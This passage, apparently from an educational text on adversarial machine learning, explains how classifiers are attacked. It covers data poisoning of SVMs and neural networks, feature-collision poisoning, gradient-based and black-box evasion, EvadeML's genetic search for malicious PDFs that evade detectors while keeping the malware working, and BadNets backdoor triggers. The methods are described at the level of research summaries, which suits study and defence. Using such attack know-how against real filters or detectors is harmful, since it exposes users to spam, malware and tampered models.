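Here D is the clean training set and D_p is the set of poisoned examples, whose size is limited, for example to 3% of D. The classifier's parameters, such as the spam filter's weights, are w, and L(S, w) is the classifier's loss on a set of examples S. V is a validation set of ordinary examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker moves first by choosing the data, and the learner responds by minimising its loss on them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. An attacker who wants one chosen input misclassified can use the same structure, but with the goal of making the loss small on that input paired with the wrong label.

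The problem is hard because the poisoned examples affect the damage only through w*, the outcome of training. To find out how to improve an example, the attacker needs the chain rule:

∂L(V, w*)/∂D_p = ∂L(V, w*)/∂w* · ∂w*/∂D_p

The derivative of the damage with respect to w* is easy to compute, but the derivative of w* with respect to D_p is not, because it describes how the result of a whole training run would change if one training example changed slightly.

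The grading example shows how this can go wrong even in one dimension. Raising the highest failing grade or the lowest passing grade by one point moves the halfway threshold by half a point. A small change to any other student's grade doesn't move the threshold, so an attacker who starts with one of those students can't tell from small changes whether to raise or lower the grade.

Another obstacle is that the damage usually has many local maxima, where every small change weakens the attack even though a much stronger one exists elsewhere. Cinà and colleagues report that even when an attacker changes only labels, finding the best set to flip is NP-hard, so attackers have to settle for approximations.

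An attacker can avoid the awkward derivative by maximising the loss on the poisoned training set, which is the same loss that the learner minimises. But a high training loss may only mean that the poisoned examples are hard to fit. When Lu and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on two neural networks, the accuracy of both went up slightly.

### One image against a support vector machine

For some classifiers, an exact formula describes how training responds to a changed example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov derived one for the support vector machine (SVM) in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides, with a penalty for examples that end up inside the margin or on the wrong side. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at the edge of the margin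 and those that incur the penalty, much as the grading procedure depends on only two students. As long as each example keeps its role, the boundary moves smoothly when the attacker moves a point, and the attacker can calculate the effect.

The attacker starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the label of the other. The attacker then trains the SVM with this point included, calculates which direction of movement would raise the validation loss fastest, and moves the point a small step that way. The attacker repeats this process until the loss barely increases. The steps must be small because the formula for this direction stops being valid when an example changes its role in the SVM. If the poisoned point itself stops being a support vector, the search cannot progress further.

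Biggio and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained SVMs on 100 images each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. In their example runs, adding a single poisoned image raised the error rate on test images from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each search began with a mislabelled copy of an image, which did much less damage before it was modified. For 7 and 1, the search started from a 7 labelled as a 1 and straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1.

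These results are for selected runs and very small training sets, in which one image is about 1% of the data. Averaged over repeated runs, the error also grows steadily with the share of poison, but with high variance, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small samples. They also assumed that the attacker has the victim's training data. They call this generally unrealistic and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

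The attacker's control over labels is harder to replace. Someone checking the training set by eye might have noticed a 7 labeled 1. Biggio and colleagues describe the need to control labels as an important practical limitation of their method.

### Poison with correct labels

Shafahi and colleagues showed that an attacker with a narrower aim can do without control over labels. Their attacker wants a neural network to put one particular image, the target t, into a wrong class. In a network of this kind, each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, and the final layer draws linear boundaries between the classes. Let φ(x) be the numbers that reach the final layer for an image x, which are called its features. The attacker picks an ordinary image b, the base, from the class in which the target should end up, and then looks for a poison image p:

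p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

The term ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² is the squared distance between the features of the poison x and those of the target t. Making it small brings the poison close to the target in the features that the final layer uses, which is why the method is called feature collision. The term ‖x − b‖² is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the base b, and keeping it small means that a person sees hardly any change. The number β balances the two terms. The search alternates between moving the features closer to the target's and pulling the pixels back towards the base.

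Suppose the target is an airplane and the base is a frog. A person labeling the poison image sees a frog and labels it correctly, although its features lie among those of the airplanes. Training then adjusts the network to classify the poison as a frog. The target airplane has almost the same features as the poison, so the network may classify it as a frog too. Training does not correct this error, because the target is not in the training set.

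The success of the attack depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. Developers with little data often use a form of transfer learning in which they take a network that somebody else trained on a large dataset and retrain only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an InceptionV3 network retrained this way to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, using a different target test image and a single poison image each time, and it always succeeded. The median confidence of the wrong answers was 99.6%. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

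Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not typical of transfer learning. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, including the poison, so it could fit every example exactly. It fit the poison by rotating its decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

A single poison image failed when the victim retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The earlier layers adjusted so that the poison's features moved back among the frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed among the airplanes. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, and used 50 poison images made from different bases. They then got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. They got airplanes classified as frogs 53% of the time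 when they chose the airplanes at random, and 70% of the time when they used the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The blending, the variety of bases and the search for matching features all seem necessary, because the attack on one test target failed whenever they left out any of them.

Fifty images are only 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set. The attacker does not need to know what else is in it, but does need to know the network and its parameters, which is realistic mainly when the victim starts from a published network. The blending also makes "clean label" a less accurate description. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their frogs do not look entirely clean, although a labeller who doesn't know the target might well miss the faint airplane.

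### General damage to neural networks

Damaging a neural network's overall accuracy has proved harder. Lu and colleagues tested several attacks that added 3% poisoned examples to the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They compared logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a three-layer neural network and convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. ResNet-18 is a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers.

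| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy without poison | Points lost to label flipping | Points lost to the new attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

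Label flipping had almost no effect on the neural networks. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled examples as there were clean ones, the two networks trained on MNIST lost no more than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Their own attack does better because it comes closer to solving the two-level problem. They use second derivatives of the loss to estimate how training responds, and they train another neural network to turn clean images into poisoned ones without changing the labels. This network produces thousands of poisoned images at once, whereas earlier methods optimised them one at a time. One earlier method took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, to poison the convolutional network on MNIST and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. The new attack took 75 hours.

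Some of the earlier methods had looked much stronger in their original tests, which used small subsets of the data. Lu and colleagues repeated two of them, including the attack on SVMs by Biggio and colleagues, on the task of telling 1s from 7s. With the share of poison fixed at 3%, both became weaker as the training set grew. The SVM attack's effect on 100 training images is therefore a poor guide to its effect on 60,000 with the same share of poison.

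The new attack lowers the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by only 1.11 points, but this more than doubles its error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. ResNet-18's error rate also more than doubles, from 5.05% to 10.59%. Lu and colleagues would still have liked the loss of accuracy to be far greater than the share of poison, which seems to be possible in simpler settings.

These figures are also for an attacker who knows the training data, the type of classifier and the training procedure. Poison designed for logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.12 points. Poison designed for the convolutional network worked against all three classifiers on MNIST, so an attacker who doesn't know the type of classifier would do best to design for the convolutional network.

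A plausible reason for the contrast with feature collision is that most ordinary inputs resemble many clean training examples, which outweigh a few percent of poisoned ones. A targeted attack only has to change the classifier's output near one image. The higher success rate for low-confidence airplanes suggests that this is easier when the image is unusual.

### How far the results carry over

Most of these success rates come from conditions that the attacks' inventors chose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) objected that researchers had not tested poisoning methods in consistent or realistic settings, even when the methods had identical aims. They developed standardised benchmarks and found that the attacks are highly sensitive to details of the test and may not generalise to realistic settings. In feature collision, for example, the same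 poison image that always works when only the final layer is retrained can fail completely when the other layers are also free to change. This sensitivity matters because, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note, industry practitioners in an earlier survey named poisoning as their top concern among threats to machine learning.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do not settle how dangerous poisoning is, mainly because they are small. Khan and Abusaqer used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They tested logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), but no neural networks. After they gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training images, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy, the SVM 4.95 and the random forest 0.75.

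The large losses are probably real, but the small differences may be due to chance. For example, on Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost 6.6 points with 10% wrong labels but only 6.0 with 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for a test set of 2,000 is about 3 points. That margin is wider than necessary for comparing classifiers on the same test images, but it is still a reason to give little weight to the random forest's losses, which all stayed below one point. Flipping labels at random is also a weaker attack than choosing which ones to flip.

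*Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) found that accuracy fell and attacks succeeded more often as the amount of poison and the size of the changes to each image increased. The paper limits these results to the one type of change it tested.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker only chooses which examples come first in training, without adding examples or changing any examples or labels. Choosing the first 75 or 100 images lowered a network's accuracy on MNIST by roughly one to two percentage points early in training. The network continued to improve, but after four passes through the data it was still less accurate than one that had seen the images in the normal order. The attack requires control over the order in which the training program reads its data, which someone who only contributes emails or pictures would not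 normally have.

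## Evasion: changing the inputs to a finished classifier

Evasion changes P_E but leaves the training data and the classifier as they are. The attacker usually does this with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the classifier gets it wrong although its true class is unchanged. Even if the training set is a perfect sample of ordinary inputs and the classifier has passed every test on them, this doesn't protect against a spammer, who decides what goes into each message.

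### Rare errors can lie close to every input

A held-out test measures how often a classifier errs on inputs from P_T, but not how far a typical input is from the nearest error. In the small spam filter's training set, only 4 of the 500 spam mails contain "meeting", so mistakes caused by that word affect at most 0.8% of spam and would hardly show up in a test on similar mail. Yet an adversary can get any of the 199 spam mails containing "watch" misclassified by adding at most one word, "meeting".

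The problem gets worse when inputs have many features. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong whenever the sum of the numbers, divided by √3,072, exceeds 2.33. That quantity also has a standard normal distribution, so the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. Raising every number by 0.042 raises the quantity by 2.33, which takes it past the threshold for the half of inputs where it was above zero. An attacker can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 50% by changing each number by about 4% of its standard deviation.

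Moving the errors elsewhere would not help. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, whichever 1% of these inputs the classifier gets wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. That distance is small compared with the distance from a typical input to the centre of the distribution, which is about 55.

The RobustBench leaderboard includes an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255, the network's accuracy falls to 0.00%.

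### One word against the small spam filter

Adding "meeting" to a watch advertisement lowers its score from +2.30 to about −0.7, so the small filter delivers it. Deleting "watch" instead would lower the score to zero, which is also low enough for delivery, but the message would no longer advertise watches.

To get the same advertisement through by poisoning, the attacker had to get 300 harmless emails accepted as legitimate before training. The evader has to add one word to every message, which is trivial for a mailing program. But the poisoned filter lets through anyone's mail about watches, while evasion helps only the messages that the spammer has altered.

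Evasion can also be easier to undo. Suppose readers report five of the altered messages and the owner adds them to the training set as spam. After retraining, the weight of "watch" barely changes, from +2.30 to +2.32, but the weight of "meeting" rises from −3.00 to −2.31. A message with both words now scores just above zero, so the filter blocks it again. Legitimate mail about meetings still gets through. The spammer has to find a new word each time the owner retrains.

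Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005 used this trick against statistical filters. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) credit the two groups with the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, made with a few well-chosen changes that left the messages readable. Biggio and Roli dispute the common belief that the field began in 2014 with attacks on image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues count Kearns and Li's 1988 work as early evasion, but this seems mistaken, since Kearns and Li studied errors in the training examples.

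### Permitted changes and the worst-case loss

The watch spammer may add any words but must keep "watch". In general, a threat model allows the adversary a set S of permitted changes, and what matters for an input x with true label y is the loss after the worst of them:

worst-case loss at (x, y) = maximum over all δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y)

With the zero-one loss, the worst-case loss on an input is 1 if any permitted change produces an error and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs whose worst-case loss is 0. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which inputs must stay unchanged.

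For images, researchers usually limit the size of δ. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard limit for CIFAR-10, under which no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Other studies limit the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, or the ℓ0 norm, the number of pixels or values that change.

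Testers cannot try every permitted change. Even in whole steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by any of 17 amounts from −8 to +8, which gives around 10^3,780 versions of one picture. Testers instead run attack programs that search for a version the classifier gets wrong, and count the classifier as correct if the search fails. The reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might find errors the current programs miss.

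The set S need not involve a norm. Biggio and Roli give the example of malware detectors that count instructions in a program. An attacker can insert instructions that never run but cannot safely delete the malicious ones, so the counts can only increase. Biggio and Roli also recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because a classifier that is more accurate on unaltered inputs may be less accurate under strong attacks.

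### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, it is possible to calculate the smallest change that produces an error. Such a classifier computes score(x) = w · x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and picks the class according to whether the score is above zero. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w · δ. For a δ of fixed Euclidean length, the effect is largest when δ points in the same direction as w or exactly the opposite one, and its size is then ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖. The shortest change that brings the score to zero therefore has the length

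distance to the boundary = |score(x)| / ‖w‖

The small spam filter has the weights +2.30 for "watch" and −3.00 for "meeting", so ‖w‖ = √(2.30² + 3.00²) = 3.78. A mail with only "watch" scores +2.30 and is 2.30 / 3.78 = 0.61 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point corresponds to a mail with 0.63 of the word "watch" and 0.48 of the word "meeting". A real mail can't contain a fraction of a word, so the smallest change the spammer can make is to add one whole word, a distance of 1.

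The formula is more useful for images, because colour values can change by fractions. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights that are all either +0.1 or −0.1, and it gives an image a score of 5. The length of w is 0.1 · √3,072 = 5.54, so the image is 5 / 5.54 = 0.90 from the boundary. If the attacker shifts every value by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 307.2 times that amount. A shift of about 0.016 is enough to reach the boundary. That is about 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which a person would probably not notice.

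Faint changes to every value can easily fool the classifier, but an attacker who may change only a few values has a much harder task. Changing one value from 0 to 1 shifts the score by only 0.1, so the attacker would have to change at least 50 values by that much.

### Following the gradient

Near any particular image, a neural network behaves approximately like a linear classifier, although it has no fixed weight for each input value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image takes the place of w, because it gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss fastest. Developers already compute gradients with respect to the network's parameters to train it, and the same software can hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image. This makes the evader's calculation much easier than the poisoner's, which also requires knowing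 how changing a training example would change the trained network.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It moves every colour value by the full permitted amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. For a linear classifier this is exactly the best ℓ∞ attack. For a neural network it is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

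new δ = project(old δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + old δ))

Here α is the step size, and "project" cuts back any part of the change that exceeds the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random permitted δ and use steps of 2/255 when they generate attacks for training. If the change to a colour value starts at zero and the gradient for that value keeps the same sign, the change reaches the limit of 8/255 after four steps and stays there. Random starting points matter because the loss can have many local maxima, so a search from one start may miss an error that a search from another would find.

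Vassilev and colleagues describe how two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks around 2013. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a deep image classifier choose a particular wrong class, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers with a malicious and a benign class, including support vector machines and small neural networks. They pushed the score as far past the boundary towards "benign" as possible, which gives the attacker some margin for error. DeepFool, a later attack, repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation, in effect reapplying the distance formula after every move.

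An attacker doesn't always need to compute a separate change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single "universal" changes that make a classifier mislabel most of the images they are added to, and these changes also worked on networks with different designs.

### What the evader has to know

Calculating a gradient directly requires the network's parameters. Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four can carry out the worst-case test of a classifier, while one who lacks some of them can query the classifier or build a substitute.

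A spammer who doesn't know the small filter's weights can still find a word that gets spam through, if they have a mailbox behind the filter. They can send a message with "watch" and 1,000 words from ordinary mail, and see that it arrives. Only "meeting" among those 1,000 words has a weight, so they can find it by halving the list about ten times, each time keeping the half that gets the message through. The search is messier against a filter with thousands of weighted words, but the spammer still learns something from each delivery.

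If the classifier also returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate a gradient without seeing the parameters. The simplest method slightly raises and lowers each input value in turn and compares the two scores. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 6,144 queries per gradient, which is slow and may look suspicious. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries in total, and some do not need scores. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original input, rejecting any step that makes the answer correct again.

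In a transfer attack, the adversary trains a substitute classifier, calculates adversarial examples for it, and submits them to the real target. This can work without any prior queries to the target, because different classifiers trained for the same task often have similar boundaries. Demontis and colleagues studied transfer for both evasion and poisoning in 2019. Vassilev and colleagues summarise their result as two factors that affect success, the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Complexity may matter because a complex substitute has weaknesses that the target doesn't share.

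Biggio and Roli doubt that a "black-box" attacker ever knows nothing about the classifier. Somebody who attacks a malware detector, for example, has to know roughly which features it uses. If the detector classifies programs by what they do when they run, an attacker who only adds code that never runs will get the same answer to every query.

### Malware that still has to work

Malware classifiers are harder to evade than image classifiers, because a careless change can break the program. Evans and his colleagues Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi tried to evade two classifiers of malicious PDF files, in an experiment Evans described in his talks. They could not follow a gradient because the classifiers, PDFrate and the 2016 version of Hidost, are random forests, whose outputs change in jumps. Their system, EvadeML, instead used genetic programming, a search that imitates mutation and selection.

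A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. EvadeML picks a random node of the tree and deletes it, replaces it, or inserts material from a harmless PDF. It then runs each variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on an isolated machine with a simulated network, and checks whether the variant still tries to contact the web addresses that the original malware contacted. The fitness of a variant is

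0.5 − classifier's score, if the file still behaves maliciously

−∞, if it does not

Both classifiers label a file malicious if its score is at least 0.5. A working variant that scores 0.7 has a fitness of −0.2, and one that scores 0.4 has a fitness of +0.1 and has evaded the classifier. The system discards broken variants because further mutation is unlikely to restore their malicious behaviour.

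A single insertion into the list of pages got 162 of the 500 malicious files past PDFrate. Hidost, which classifies files by the paths through their tree of objects, usually took more work to evade, but one sequence of 85 edits got 198 files past it. Evans noted that Hidost's structural features were supposed to withstand even the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack".

Evasive variants transferred much better from Hidost to PDFrate than in the other direction. Of the 500 variants that evaded Hidost, 387 also evaded PDFrate, but only 2 of the 500 made for PDFrate evaded an earlier version of Hidost. An attacker who did not know which of the two detectors a victim used would do much better to develop variants against Hidost.

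After one round of retraining on the evasive variants, Hidost wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless files in one collection and 30% in another, up from almost none. Retraining worked better when the training set also contained all the harmless files available to the attacker. Evasion then succeeded for 11% of the malicious files, with a false positive rate of 7%, which would still be high enough to annoy users if a mail server blocked attachments at that rate.

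The small filter recovered from evasion much more easily, because the owner added only five messages and "meeting" remained a good sign of legitimate mail. EvadeML inserted many kinds of material from harmless files, so a classifier trained to treat this material as suspicious also treated the harmless files that contained it as suspicious.

### How robust the best image classifiers are

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench results with the accuracy of classifiers trained without any defence. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

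| Benchmark and permitted change | Robust accuracy of the most robust model | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary accuracy of any undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

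The best defended model still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under the usual attack. It also misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. These figures date from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so some later improvements may be missing.

Amini and colleagues set all four records with the technique in *MeanSparse* (2024). They start with a network trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. Before each activation function (the step that makes a layer's output non-linear), they replace values close to their average with that average. Small changes to the image then often have no effect on later layers.

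Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly. The RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020 lists a 2018 network at 44.04% and a best result of 65.87%. It also lists four published defences that classified 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but kept less than 2% of that accuracy under AutoAttack.

Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing different network designs. Bunzel could match 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 models with an undefended network of exactly the same design, and the robust ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. For the 30 ImageNet models, the average difference was 8.5 points. Different groups published these accuracies using different training recipes, so the differences do not precisely measure how much the defence reduces accuracy.

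More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that reaching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

### Whether tiny changes represent real attackers

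Most of this work assumes that the attacker must keep the image almost identical to the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues objected that researchers had rarely identified a real attacker with this restriction. A spammer can rewrite an entire message as long as it still advertises the product, and nobody compares it with an earlier draft. Evasion in practice is often crude. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, mention phishing pages whose makers cropped or blurred images.

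RobustBench responded in 2020 that robustness to small changes has many other uses. Networks trained for it can be better starting points for new tasks, easier to interpret, and more resistant to other kinds of change. These benefits are a good reason to study small changes, but most of them are not about security, so they do little to answer the objection.

A stronger reply is that almost any larger set of permitted changes includes the small ones. If an attacker can make a classifier fail by shifting colour values by 8/255, an attacker with more freedom can do so too. A classifier with low robust accuracy is therefore vulnerable under many threat models. But a classifier that withstands all the small changes can still fail on others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested this by letting an attacker change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by any amount.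 Networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel kept less than 10% accuracy under the strongest attacks.

The standard limit can also be too loose. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, and that people would therefore score only about 90%. An altered image of a horse that no longer looks like a horse does not meet the definition of an adversarial example, so it should not count against a classifier. The record of 75.28% is therefore closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

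Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore seems right for claims about security, where the permitted changes should be those an attacker could really make. Small changes are useful mainly because they usually preserve the true label, so a test can check millions of altered images without asking a person about each one. EvadeML could do without this assumption only because a machine could check whether the malware still worked.

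### Whether the cause is fragile features

Researchers also disagree about why such small changes are so effective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain many faint patterns that help predict the class but that people don't use. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use them, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change.

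A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an input has one sturdy feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time, and 1,000 faint ones. Each faint feature averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the faint features is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise largely cancels out. If an attacker shifts each faint feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class, the classifier is right less than 0.1% of the time. A classifier that used only the sturdy feature would still be right 90% of the time, as long as the attacker couldn't change that feature by much. Like the models in the table, it would be far more robust but noticeably less accurate on unaltered inputs.

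For evidence, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network assigned them to the wrong classes, then used those wrong classes as the labels. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled the original network, but training on them taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images. The two results are compatible if fragile features explain some adversarial examples but not others.

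Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They sample inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident enough. They estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. The network's "cat" region therefore extends in almost every direction and includes a vast number of images that look like noise to people.

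In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072. This makes it plausible that most images are fairly close to every class. However, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the largest change allowed by the 8/255 limit has a length of only 1.7, so the model does not explain why such small changes suffice. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This correlation supports their account but does not establish that the dimension causes the vulnerability. The dimension could instead result from relying on faint patterns, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

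Robust classifiers can still judge images differently from people, which suggests that robust training doesn't simply remove the features people don't use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with people. They made 1,008 images by adjusting the input of an image generator until one classifier favoured one class, such as "lion", and another favoured a different class, such as "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

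The four classifiers' figures, all near 50%, had to average 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagreed and a person had to pick one of their answers, exactly one matched the person's choice. The individual figures could have differed, but none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore share some of people's criteria, but still rely on patterns that people don't use or weigh the shared criteria differently.

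## Attacks that do not fit neatly into either kind

Poisoning changes the training data and evasion changes the input that the deployed classifier has to judge, so what the attacker changed should be enough to tell them apart. An attacker can change either one, both or neither, which gives four combinations.

| | Deployed input unchanged | Deployed input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data unchanged | No attack: ordinary errors and accidental shifts | Evasion alone: adding "meeting" to a watch advertisement |
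| Training data changed | Poisoning alone: getting a filter to block a competitor's mail | Both: a backdoor, or the red herring attack on Polygraph |

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe a clear case of poisoning alone. The attacker takes examples of a class that the classifier has no label for and adds them to the training set under the label of a known class. In one experiment, they relabelled every CIFAR-10 training image of one class as another, and repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs. They suggest that such an attack could defeat an access control system. A person the system should turn away would then need no disguise to get in. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack, because the test set contains no examples of the class that has no label.

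That person's arrival does change P_E, since it adds an input that would not otherwise have occurred. The table therefore has to distinguish inputs the attacker altered from inputs the attacker only sent, because otherwise every spam message would count as evasion.

Some evasion attacks look like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", small patterns that act like triggers on networks nobody has poisoned. An attacker who uses one changes only the inputs. Even in ImageNet networks trained to resist weak evasion attacks, one search found patterns that succeeded more than 70% of the time. Finding a working trigger in a network therefore does not prove that somebody planted it.

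### BadNets

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and usually labels them with the class the attacker wants. The classifier learns the ordinary task and also learns to assign that label when the trigger is present. The attacker can then add the trigger to any input they want misclassified.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this on neural networks. They imagined a customer who pays somebody else to train a network and accepts it if it does well on the customer's own held-out examples. In one experiment, the network had to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The malicious trainer added copies of training images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, pasted onto the sign. Each copy had a randomly chosen wrong label. The results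 fill all four cells of the table:

| Accuracy | Signs without the yellow square | Signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained network | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Poisoned network | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The square alone lowers the honest network's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, and the poisoning alone lowers accuracy by 3.6. If these effects added up, the accuracy in the last cell would be 78.4%, but it is 1.3%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the combination, which the customer cannot test without knowing the trigger. Random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the network must still distinguish the signs to be wrong this consistently.

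Gu and colleagues also trained networks to classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. This worked on 90% to 94% of test images, depending on whether the trigger was the yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On MNIST, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Across all 90 combinations of a true digit and a desired wrong digit, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel, and the error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

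Other researchers had already designed stickers that make an honestly trained network misread a stop sign. The network's existing weaknesses determine what those stickers look like. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose an unsuspicious pattern in advance and doesn't need to calculate a gradient for each new sign.

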